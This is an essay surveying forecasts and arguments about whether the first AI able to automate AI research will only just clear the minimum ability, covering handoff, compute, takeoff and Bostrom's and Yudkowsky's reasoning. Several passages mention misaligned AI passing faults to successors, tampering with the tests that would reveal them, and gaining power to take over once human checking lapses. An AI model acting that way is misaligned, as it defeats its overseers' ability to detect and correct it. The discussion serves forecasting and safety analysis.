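# Will the first AI able to automate AI research be barely good enough to do it?

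## What automating AI research means, and where the minimum lies

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do some or all of the work of designing, building and testing better AI systems. One conjecture is that the first AI able to do this research without people will be barely good enough for the job. The idea is based on a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has called humans about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because they filled that niche first.

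The minimal threshold is the lowest ability at which AIs could keep AI research moving with no human researchers. An AI system's margin is how far its ability exceeds that threshold. The conjecture is that the first system past the threshold will be barely good enough, meaning that its margin will be small. Judging whether this is right requires some knowledge of what AI researchers do and a test for when AIs could do it alone.

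### The work and its inputs

A round of AI research starts with a question, such as whether a different training method would improve the model or why the model behaves oddly on a particular test. Researchers then design an experiment, write the code, gather the data, and run the experiment, often across many machines, while watching for crashes. Something usually breaks and needs debugging. Finally, they interpret the results, which tends to raise the next question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes roughly these stages.

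The same work can also be divided by job, as Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) do in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In their breakdown, research scientists come up with hypotheses, choose among ideas, allocate computing power and interpret unexpected results. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and build datasets. They also rank the tasks roughly by how hard each looks to automate, with engineering the easiest, followed by conducting experiments, then ideation, and finally strategy and leadership.

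*Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the most detailed list, with more than sixty tasks. It includes a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports its own progress on a similar scale. It says Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

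Averages like that hide a lot of variation between tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an open model for mathematics and web search, rates how independently AI worked on each part of the project. Running experiments and engineering the deployment scored 4 out of 5, meaning AI worked alone towards goals people had set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms scored 2, meaning AI only followed procedures people had written. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a similar pattern at a much larger company, where Claude matches or beats skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them at choosing goals. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports that agents make progress mainly where success is easy to verify.

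AI could, however, reach the minimal threshold without scoring 5 on every line of the list, because the list describes how humans do research. Epoch AI notes that AIs may not need to write memos summarising key takeaways if they can communicate some other way, and that they might advance the field in ways that look nothing like current practice. Some items could therefore be unnecessary, but AI would probably still need to choose well what to study, since flawless experiments on worthless questions would not advance the field.

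Labour is also only one input to AI research. Experiments use compute, meaning time on specialised chips, and models need data to learn from. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) attributes AI progress either to more compute and data or to better software, which includes model architectures, training algorithms, ways of procuring good data and the tools around a model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that after 2028 new text from the internet will probably not arrive fast enough to keep AI improving even at its present rate. In AI research, an agent can partly get around this shortage by changing some code, running it and learning from whether the change helped. But large training runs can take three months or more, and an AI that replaced every human researcher would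 still have to wait for them and work with the same chips.

It would also still depend on people to make those chips. AI production, which means building and powering the hardware, includes chip factories, the machines that equip them and the power stations that run them. The conjecture is only about research, so an AI could pass the minimal threshold while humans still did all the physical work.

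### Taking the people away

In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposed a test for where the threshold lies, which is to imagine removing the humans from a sector of the economy and ask how far its output would fall.

In every major sector so far, output would fall by 100% if people stopped working in it. Cotra's example is farming. If no human could do any farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and everyone would starve, as they would have in the year 1000. If farmers kept working but lost their machines, yields would probably drop by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, each making the other more productive.

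This is why some impressive statistics are weak evidence of how close AI is to the threshold. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of November 2026. This shows that AI contributes a great deal, but research could still stop completely if the people left.

To compare Cotra's milestones, let *h* be the share of progress that would be lost if the humans were removed, and *m* the share that would be lost if the AIs were removed. In farming, with machines in place of AIs, *h* is 100% and *m* is above 90%.

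| Milestone | Condition | Meaning for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *h* below 100% | AIs alone make some progress, however slow |
| Parity | *m* greater than *h* | Losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the humans |
| Full automation | *h* below 25% | Without its human technical staff, the leading company's progress would slow by less than a quarter |
| Supremacy | *h* below zero | Removing the humans would speed things up |

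Adequacy is another name for the minimal threshold. Supremacy already exists in chess, where a human working with a computer can do no better than accept its every move. Full automation is Cotra's working definition. Cotra calls its 25% figure "pretty arbitrary" and places the threshold somewhat beyond parity. This definition is also a narrower test than the others because it removes only one company's technical staff, while researchers elsewhere keep working.

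AIs that have reached adequacy can "do AI research without humans", but they could still be very far from full automation. If *h* is 99%, they would need a century to do alone what the company does in a year with its people. If *h* is 25%, they would need sixteen months.

Adequacy also depends on how long AIs can keep research going on their own. Cotra guessed that the AI agents of the time, left entirely alone, would get "catastrophically stuck" and bring research to a halt within weeks. She wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of them writing terrible code for years might eventually push the frontier forward a little, and that would count. For this test, flashes of brilliance matter less than the ability to notice a dead end and back out of it without help.

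Other writers set a higher standard. Forethought has in mind a system that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, which rules out glaring weaknesses that a merely adequate system could have. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* includes an even stricter standard, AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task they could do remotely, at least twice as fast and within a factor of five on cost. "Barely good enough" would be a strange description of such a system, because even if it only just met that standard, it would be far better than adequate, which is the threshold that matters for the conjecture.

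### First able and first used

"The first AI to automate AI research" can mean the earliest AI good enough to do the work, whether or not anyone ever leaves it to work alone, or the AI in use when a company actually hands the work over. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call this transfer "handoff". They count it as complete only once AI agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions, including which questions to pursue and whether to start a costly training run or release a model.

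Handoff is gradual, and some parts of it are happening faster than others. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues judged that frontier companies were close to handing off the execution of the work. Review was well on the way too, since other AIs did most of the monitoring and people looked at less than 0.01% of what the agents did. Decision-making had shifted least, and humans still set the broad direction and made the consequential decisions.

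A company has no reason to complete the handoff at adequacy. With *h* at 99%, doing so would slow its laboratory to a hundredth of its speed. Cotra makes this point, and adds that adequacy may therefore go unnoticed. A company has a commercial reason to complete the handoff only when people add very little or start to get in the way.

People may slow the research sooner than the AIs' abilities alone would suggest. Anthropic reports that Claude spends around 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. As other steps speed up, those that people still handle take a growing share of the total time, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Removing people would remove this delay, so *h* can fall even while the AIs' research skill stays the same. Competition between companies adds to the pressure to remove them. These effects don't bring handoff back down to the minimum, but they could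 narrow the gap.

So the answer may depend on whether the question is about the first AI able to automate AI research or the one that actually takes it over. Suppose a company trains four more frontier models after the first able one, and hands the research to the fourth. The first may be barely good enough, while the one that takes over has four models' worth of further improvement and could be comfortably capable.

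### One copy and a million copies

"Barely sufficient" describes the ability of a single copy of an AI, regardless of how many copies are running. Software is easy to copy, and Chan and colleagues estimate how many copies a large developer could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. Frontier companies today employ thousands. The estimate assumes expert-level AIs that cost about as much to run as current models, and the company would want some of that capacity for its customers.

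The minimum also depends on how many copies of the AI can run at once. Cotra's thought experiment replaces the human staff with giant teams of agents, so it tests a whole workforce, and how good each copy must be depends on how far quantity can make up for quality. If a thousand mediocre researchers can find by trial and error what one good researcher finds by judgement, the threshold could be below the level of a competent human scientist. But trial and error uses compute, and all the copies would share the same chips. Chan and colleagues also allow that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. In that case each copy must be better, and adding copies achieves little until the AI reaches that level. Either way, we can infer very little about what a million copies could do from knowing that one copy is barely good enough.

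### Takeoff, oversight and misalignment

Takeoff is the transition from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. The fast takeoff that worries people most is a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AIs using a roughly fixed stock of chips improve AI software so quickly that they make years of progress in months or less.

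The oversight window is the period in which AIs can already automate AI research but people can still understand, check and correct the AIs' work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues treat oversight as a combination of understanding and informed control, so the window could close because people can no longer follow the research, or because they can follow it but lack the time or staff to change its course.

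Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims or habits its developers did not intend. Participants in a workshop described by Toner and colleagues pointed out that it could emerge by accident in training, or that a malicious actor could cultivate it on purpose. Developers cannot yet reliably prevent it. Automated research makes misalignment more dangerous because an AI that helps to train its successor could pass on its faults, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that it could also tamper with the tests that would reveal them.

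## The case that the first such AI will be barely good enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls humanity "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The reasoning is that a civilisation starts as soon as some species is able to start one. A species with more than the minimum ability would have had to evolve past that minimum without starting a civilisation on the way.

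Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes the same point with a thought experiment. If a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilisation, a species less intelligent than ours would have built one and would now be discussing intelligence in our place.

### Room above human ability

A species could start a civilisation with the minimum intelligence needed and then become cleverer, so people alive today could be above that minimum. The blogger bternarytau argues in *How intelligent are we?* (2018) that humans have not had time to become cleverer since civilisation began. Getting from chimpanzee-like brains to human ones took about 5 million years, while farming began only about 12,000 years ago.

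*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) uses a formula from evolutionary biology to show how slowly natural selection works. A mutation that raises its bearers' reproductive success by a fraction *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. With a 3% advantage and a population of half a million, that is 875 generations, or almost 22,000 years at 25 years per generation, so a mutation like this that appeared when farming began would still be spreading.

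Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argued that AI need not stop at the human level. Yudkowsky describes human intelligence as a layer of icing on a chimpanzee cake, since human and chimpanzee brains share most of their anatomy and the human one is mainly larger. People play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot tigers, and most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. It would be a strange coincidence if the first design that worked at all were also the best possible. In a 2009 answer for Edge, an online magazine, Bostrom had already contrasted human brain power with the speed of light, which is fixed.

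Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects to this use of the comparison. He argues that humans differ from chimpanzees mostly because they went from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having both, a change that can happen only once. Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection in a 2013 paper. He accepts that our ancestors crossed some one-time thresholds, but doubts that so young a species is already 99% of the way over them, when it could as easily be 10% or 0.03%. For instance, humans can talk, but they cannot copy a complete skill from one head to another, as AIs might.

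That dispute is about how far AI could surpass humans. The conjecture about AI research doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns the minimum ability needed to do the research. Even if Vinding is right that no AI will ever be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, the first AI able to do research alone could still be barely able to do it.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the biological model for the conjecture, assumes that if a smaller change had been enough for civilisation, it would have evolved first. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* asks whether something like 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating it. If so, there may have been an easier route to civilisation that evolution did not take, and humans may be some way above the minimum needed for it. The archaeological record is relevant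 to that question, but the argument about AI does not depend on the answer, because it can be made from separate premises.

### The argument applied to AI

Applying the idea to AI means replacing species with AI systems and civilisation with AI research. Two premises carry over. The first system past a threshold gets there first however narrowly it passes, and greater ability is harder to produce than less. Written out in full, the argument runs:

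1. There is a minimal threshold of ability for doing AI research without people.
2. The first AI system to reach that level is the first able to automate AI research, however narrowly it passes.
3. Greater ability is harder to produce than less, so developers reach lower levels before higher ones.
4. Developers raise ability in small steps, so the last system below the threshold is only slightly less able than the first system above it.
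5. Therefore the first AI able to automate AI research will be barely good enough to do it.

The claim about passing first is close to true by definition. The claim about difficulty is easy to accept in biology. Yudkowsky notes that the human brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy and that large heads make childbirth harder. In AI, more ability takes more compute, more data or better ideas.

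Yudkowsky doubts a stronger version of the claim, that each gain in intelligence takes more work than the last. The human lineage shows no sign that evolution took ten times as long for each successive improvement. But the argument requires only that reaching a high level takes more total work than reaching a low one, which would be true even if every improvement took the same amount of work.

The argument therefore depends mostly on each model being only a small improvement on the last. Suppose we could measure research ability in points, and the threshold for automating AI research were 100. If one model scores 98 and the next scores 103, the new model exceeds the threshold by 3 points, which is less than its 5-point improvement over the previous model. This margin can never be larger than the improvement. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the two models' scores,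 the expected margin is half the improvement.

Uneven steps make the expected margin larger than the average step would suggest. Suppose AI progresses through ten steps, nine of them 1 point long and one 11 points long. The average step is 2 points, and if all the steps were that size, the expected margin would be 1. Here it is 3.25, because the long step covers 11 of the 20 points and so has a 55% chance of containing the threshold. A long run of small improvements is therefore only modestly reassuring if the field occasionally makes a big one.

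"Barely good enough" may also mean less able than a human researcher. The mathematician I. J. Good imagined runaway self-improvement starting from a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky thinks the process needs far less. Natural selection produced human intelligence with no foresight, although by one rough estimate it went through between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms to do so. An AI might search far fewer designs than evolution did, with less insight than a human computer scientist, and still find improvements. It could then use each improvement to look for the next, whereas evolution never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutation. If this works, developers could reach the threshold sooner than a comparison with good human researchers would suggest.

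### Why a company might not wait

The argument also has a commercial version, about the AI that companies use. A company gains from delegating research once an AI does it faster or more cheaply than the staff, counting the time and money spent checking its work and fixing its mistakes. Waiting for a better model usually gains the company little, since it can switch when that model arrives.

Waiting for a better model may even delay it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), on AI's progress in software engineering, points out that AIs that are more useful for AI research speed up AI progress. A company that declines to use them gives up some of that speed. The leading companies have not held back from using such AIs. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues described AI systems as increasingly integral to these companies' research.

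A large part of the effort of delegating research to AIs goes into checking their work, so there is a temptation to check less. Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve relying on AIs more as they improve. Checking everything the AIs produce slows progress. A company that checks less will find delegation worthwhile sooner, with a less able model.

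Cotra points out that no company would complete the handoff to a barely adequate AI. The relevant threshold for a company is the level of ability at which delegating to the AI is worthwhile, which may be far above the minimum needed to automate the research. The commercial version of the argument therefore predicts only that the AI a company relies on will be barely good enough to be worth relying on.

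Companies hand over research tasks gradually, so an AI that has just started designing experiments may be barely good enough at that, but far better than it needs to be at the coding it was given two years earlier. The commercial version of the argument therefore applies best to the most recently delegated task. It gives little reason to think that an AI running the whole research programme would be close to the minimum ability needed for every task.

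### What has to be true

The argument holds only if ability rises in small steps, one overall ability determines whether an AI succeeds, and crossing the threshold does not itself cause a leap in ability. Each of these assumptions has critics.

The claim that progress comes in small steps is easier to defend for evolution than for engineering. A mutation can spread only if it immediately helps its bearer, or at least does little harm, so complicated organs have to evolve through a long series of useful intermediates. Engineers can picture a finished design and build towards it. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel. People use it everywhere, but evolution has produced it only a handful of times, because half a wheel is no use to an animal. Those who expect the first AI able to automate AI research to be well above the minimum deny that AI developers move in small steps. The question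 then depends on how much better each frontier model is than the one before.

The assumption of one overall ability matters because an AI can narrowly pass a threshold on a single scale. People who think there is no such scale point to the variety of the work. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* imagines AI research as 200 activities, with AI vastly superhuman at 150 of them, moderately superhuman at 40, and about as good as people, or worse, at the remaining 10. If those 10 make up even 1% of the work, they limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 100, however good the AI is at everything else.

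The AI's weaknesses matter more when no people are left to cover for them. If it cannot do one essential thing, such as recognising that a line of research is hopeless, the work could stop. The first AI able to automate the research would then be barely good enough at its worst essential skill and perhaps far beyond human level at most of the others. Calling it barely good enough would be accurate for that one skill but misleading as a description of the whole system.

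The third condition is the hardest to reconcile with Yudkowsky's own view. The article *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that "some kind of dam broke" when human intelligence arrived. Chimpanzees do not write scientific papers, even bad ones, and no one has dug up a clumsy attempt by *Homo erectus* to build a nuclear reactor. The essay *The Problem* similarly predicts that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to AI that far surpasses people.

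Whether a sudden leap in ability would make the conjecture false depends on when it happens. If a missing ability emerged during a training run and the model's other abilities rose sharply with it, the finished model could be far past the threshold when first tested, and the conjecture would be false. But the first able AI would still have been barely good enough if the leap came afterwards, because the model improved itself or built a better successor.

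In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky mostly discusses the later kind of leap. He predicts a "bottleneck or breakthrough" pattern, in which a self-improving AI either gets stuck without outside help or takes off. He argues that the range between these outcomes, where an AI improves itself slowly and steadily, could be narrow, and that any AI within it would be moving towards takeoff. On this view, the first AI able to automate AI research could be barely good enough to do it, but would not stay that way for long.

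The human precedent for a leap may not apply to AI. In an online debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he had at first found the comparison with chimpanzees fairly compelling. After looking into the details, he concluded that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human leap, and that training an AI would involve no such shift. If he is right, the speed of the human takeover is weaker evidence that crossing a threshold brings a sudden gain.

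### A small margin is compatible with a powerful AI

If Bostrom is right, humans themselves are barely sufficient, yet they have landed on the Moon and built nuclear weapons. "Barely good enough" describes an AI's ability relative to one demanding job, AI research, so an AI that only just managed that job could still be better than any person at many other things.

The first such AI could also work in large numbers. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than fifty thousand people, who chose their moves by majority vote with advice from a few strong young players. According to Yudkowsky, the team played far better than its best members could have alone, though Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Numbers and organisation made up for much of the players' individual weakness, and AIs should be able to share what they know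 more easily than a crowd of strangers can.

Even if the first such AI is barely good enough, AI may not stay near that threshold for long. In the 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected adequacy within the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year of that. On those guesses, AI would go from adequacy, where it can just manage alone, to supremacy, where people hold it back, in about three years. Forethought argues that the later stages could be quick because better AI researchers build better AI researchers, and this feedback might outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

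The argument gives no assurance of safety either, because none of its premises concerns what an AI is trying to do. An AI barely able to do the research could be misaligned, and even if it were not, its mistakes could do damage. By the same reasoning about thresholds, the first AI able to cause a catastrophe might also be barely able to. It would need even less ability if people had already put it in charge of the systems it could damage. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company that stops checking its AIs because checking slows it down may be giving them the power to take over.

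## The case that it will arrive well above the minimum

The argument for a small margin depends on research ability being a single quantity, rising in small steps, and not jumping at the threshold. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the first AI able to do AI research alone could be well above the minimum it needs.

### Waiting for the lagging skill

AI research takes many skills, and an AI working without people needs all of them. The skills that reach the required level early keep improving while the last one catches up, so by the time an AI can do the whole job, it may be far better than it needs to be at most of it.

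AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2014) that a "human-level AI" that matched people at every mental skill would in practice be well beyond them at many. For example, any AI built today with the full set of human skills would also be much better than people at arithmetic.

To see how the surplus builds up, suppose research requires a score of 100 in each of five skills, and each skill improves by 10 points a year.

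| Skill | Level today | Years until it reaches 100 | Level when the last skill reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 90 | 1 | 150 |
| Running experiments | 80 | 2 | 140 |
| Interpreting results | 70 | 3 | 130 |
| Thinking of new ideas | 60 | 4 | 120 |
| Choosing what to study | 40 | 6 | 100 |

The AI can do research alone only after six years. By then, its coding is 50 points better than the job requires, and its average skill level is 128. If all skills improve at the same rate, each skill's surplus equals its starting lead over the lagging skill. If coding instead improved by 20 points a year, it would reach 210 in those six years.

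Developers can shrink the surplus by working on whatever is weakest. In the example, the five skills start a combined 160 points short and gain a combined 50 points a year. If developers could divide those gains among the skills however they liked, they could bring every skill to 100 after 3.2 years, with no surplus. Real developers have less freedom, and they don't always work on the weakest skill. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, says in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) that he believes AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data and practice environments, and that they work especially hard on coding, which is already a strength. Toner, in the conference talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, likewise expects AI's abilities to stay extremely uneven.

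An AI with uneven abilities might bring a sudden jump in performance when it takes over a job. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to drive everywhere, they could be far better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts is sceptical of this argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of mental work people do). It argues that the same thing should happen whenever one process replaces another, yet large jumps in technology are rare. One reason is that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with navigation. But some strengths are hard to use this way, such as a computer's quick reactions, which are little help while a person is steering.

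Researchers already benefit from an AI's coding, but much of its speed is wasted while it waits for them to make decisions. That speed would all come into use at once when the research no longer needed people.

A surplus in one skill doesn't give the AI any slack in the job as a whole. In the example, an AI that scored 150 at coding but 99 at choosing what to study would fall short. If the margin means how much ability the AI could lose and still do research alone, it is zero. The surplus matters because people may have to deal with the AI's strongest skills as well as its weakest. An AI with mediocre judgement about research could still write code too intricate for its reviewers to follow.

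### Bigger steps than evolution takes

Even an AI with only one skill could far exceed the threshold if ability increases a lot from one frontier model to the next.

Evolution proceeds through huge numbers of nearly identical designs, but AI developers have good reasons to take larger steps. Nobody trained a model 90% as big as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, before training GPT-3. When compute is the main expense, making a model 1% bigger than the last one means paying again for almost the same model, while doubling its size may be worth the money.

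Some arithmetic shows how strong this incentive is. If training cost is proportional to model size, a developer who worked up to a given size in steps of 1% would spend about 101 times the cost of the final model on the whole series. Doubling the size each time would reduce the total to about twice the cost of the final model.

The actual steps have sometimes been much larger than a doubling. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another article on the If Anyone Builds It website, compares models by their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, roughly ten times as many as GPT-3. Human brains are only three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains, and our ancestors' brains took millions of years to grow by that much.

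But a model with ten times the parameters is less than ten times as able. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay by Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, roughly estimated that each tenfold increase in effective compute raised language models by about one standard deviation on the scale of human performance. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. One standard deviation would take an average member of a profession to about the 84th percentile. A doubling of effective compute would add only 0.3 of a standard deviation. The expected margin from a tenfold step would be half the step, or half a standard deviation, which is noticeable but hardly a difference in kind.

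The margin should also be larger if AI reaches the threshold during a rush of investment than if it does so after a long period of slow progress. Developers take big steps when gains are easy, for instance because they have only just started spending serious money on training. They will probably take smaller steps later, when another tenfold increase in spending would strain the supply of chips or cash.

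A large step also needn't go far past the minimum if developers know what they are aiming for. AI Impacts imagines that existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and that guns would become a hundred times more useful at 500. Gunmakers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. AI Impacts uses the example to show that performance can jump without a jump in value for money. But the example also suggests that gunmakers would have little reason to go on to 900, because every extra metre per second is expensive.

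AI developers don't know how capable a model must be to automate AI research. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* argues that nobody understands intelligence well enough to tell how far present models are from whatever threshold humans crossed. A developer may therefore overshoot the threshold by most of the improvement from one model to the next, and find out only by testing the finished model.

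### The uranium pile

People who argue for a large margin often compare AI to nuclear fission. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Suppose a pile of uranium starts with a thousand free neutrons, and each one leads on average to 0.99 neutrons in the next round. After a thousand rounds, the reaction has almost certainly died out. If each neutron leads to 1.01 instead, there will be about 21 million neutrons. *If Anyone Builds It* calls this a threshold effect, because a little more of the same uranium makes an enormous difference to the outcome.

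A nuclear pile gives off too little radiation to kill anyone until it passes the critical point, when the radiation quickly builds up. The first pile to give off a lethal dose can therefore give off many lethal doses. If AI research works like this, with each improved AI helping to make more than one further improvement, AI could go from harmless to overwhelming with little in between.

The first nuclear pile to go critical is only just critical. It contains slightly more uranium than the pile before it, but its reaction grows fast. In the same way, the first AI able to keep research going could be barely able to, while the AIs it builds are far better. The comparison supports the view that AI would spend only a short time near the threshold. Whether it would depends on whether AI progress speeds up further progress enough, which is a question for growth models.

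The comparison does count against a related claim, that the first AI able to cause a global catastrophe would be barely able to do so. Causing one probably takes more ability than making an AI somewhat better. If so, self-improvement would start first, and it could raise an AI's ability well past the level needed for catastrophe before that AI did any harm.

The first AI able to automate AI research could still be much better at it than necessary if a leap during training produces it, and *If Anyone Builds It* describes one way this could happen. AI might need a dozen ingredients, such as long-term memory, and lack only one until a laboratory supplies it. This differs from the lagging-skill argument only in that the last skill arrives suddenly, so it too may exceed the minimum.

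### General intelligence as all-or-nothing

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues that an AI either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. Ruthenis compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A set of rules that falls just short of this cannot make up the difference with extra time. People seem to be universal in a similar way, because they can form new concepts for any subject, from particle physics to geopolitics, and build further concepts on those. Ruthenis thinks language models only apply a vast stock of concepts acquired in training.

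This doesn't yet imply that the first general AI would be strong. Ruthenis accepts that general intelligence could start out weak, with little computing power and with older habits overriding it most of the time. *Homo sapiens* had modern-sized brains for thousands of years before building any civilisation.

The argument for a large margin rests on what Ruthenis calls an "agency overhang". Companies already give language models enormous compute and training. If those models lack general intelligence, then whoever discovers how to produce it will do so in a system with far more compute and training than general intelligence requires. Ruthenis fears that such a system could go from weak to strongly superhuman within a few steps of a single training run, too quickly for anyone to extract a weak version and study it.

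The comparison with Turing-completeness can also be used against this case. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, is Turing-complete, but it would be impractical for ordinary work such as running a payroll. Universality concerns what a system could do with unlimited time, whereas AI research has to be done in a limited time. An AI could also become universal through gradual improvements in several ordinary abilities, with no visible change when it did. *Relative ability*, a wiki page on the forum LessWrong, allows for general intelligence well below the human level. No known animal has general intelligence at that level, but AI might develop along a different path from the one evolution took.

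The overhang is the more worrying part of the argument because it only requires that today's models lack something important and have much more than enough of everything else. That could be true even if general intelligence isn't strictly all-or-nothing.

### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes thinks they do lack something, and that supplying it will take a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. His evidence is the human brain. He sees the cortex, its folded outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit inside a small genome. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to this design.

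He guesses that AI built on this core could learn to think at human level and speed on something like a single gaming graphics card. Once it did anything impressive, he expects it would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in almost every field. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress based on language models. He estimates that this last step would take two years at the high end, and he doesn't rule out a single training run taking the AI all the way to superintelligence.

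Byrnes expects most of the research on a brain-like AI to go into getting it to do anything that language models can't, with little left to do after that. Language models become useful early by imitating human writing. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. But an algorithm that could reach human understanding unaided could probably keep improving. By the time it was good at AI research, it would be good at nearly everything else, so a barely sufficient version might exist for only a few days in the middle of training, if at all.

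Greenblatt replied that a worse version of a technology usually comes first. Before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a huge cluster of chips should be able to get a clumsier version of the same algorithm working, perhaps combined with a language model. Greenblatt expects that this system would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before the superintelligence could be trained on a gaming card. Greenblatt estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

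Another reader objected to Byrnes's view on the grounds that evolution has to work through useful intermediates. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of many parts that each helped before the rest existed, and engineers who discovered some of them should get a partly capable AI. Another commenter replied that the order of discovery matters. Steam engines developed from cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes himself answered that weak versions will exist but won't impress anyone until the work is nearly done.

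I think this exchange leaves his forecast possible and his numbers poorly supported.

Greenblatt estimated about a 10% chance of a sudden jump equal to at least two years of ordinary AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research.

History also gives reason for caution, since AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in which a technology gained more than ten years' worth of progress in one advance. New inventions sometimes start out strong in some respect. The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, but it did not fly very far, fast or high, which were the qualities people cared about.

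### The steady gains of language models

Language models have so far improved without an obvious leap. If Anyone Builds It grants that their time horizon has risen along a fairly smooth curve for years. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Investors have also put a lot of money into models well short of superintelligence. Greenblatt counts this investment as modest evidence that about doubles the odds of gradual progress over a sudden leap, because the older picture of a leap from obscurity gave no reason to expect it.

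Byrnes answers that the curve describes the wrong kind of AI. In the 2026 interview he dropped his earlier claim that language models would "plateau", and conceded that their abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. But he still expects them to fail when they have to keep building new concepts on top of other new concepts over long periods. He says that millions of people sealed on a planet for thousands of years would invent language, science and a global economy, and he doubts that millions of language models in a sealed box would do anything similar.

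AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026, including disproofs of the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, did not change Byrnes's mind. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he compares such results with the two centuries mathematicians spent building modern number theory. He argues that experts could absorb the unit distance proof quickly because it used ideas they already had.

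Even if Byrnes is right about that limit, language models may still reach the minimal threshold. Adequacy requires only that AIs make some progress alone, and much AI research consists of modest improvements to known methods. If language models get there first, the first AI able to automate AI research could be barely good enough, and the leap Byrnes expects would come with a later system. He acknowledges this possibility and considers it the lesser problem. In 2025 he estimated that the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away, whereas Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years.

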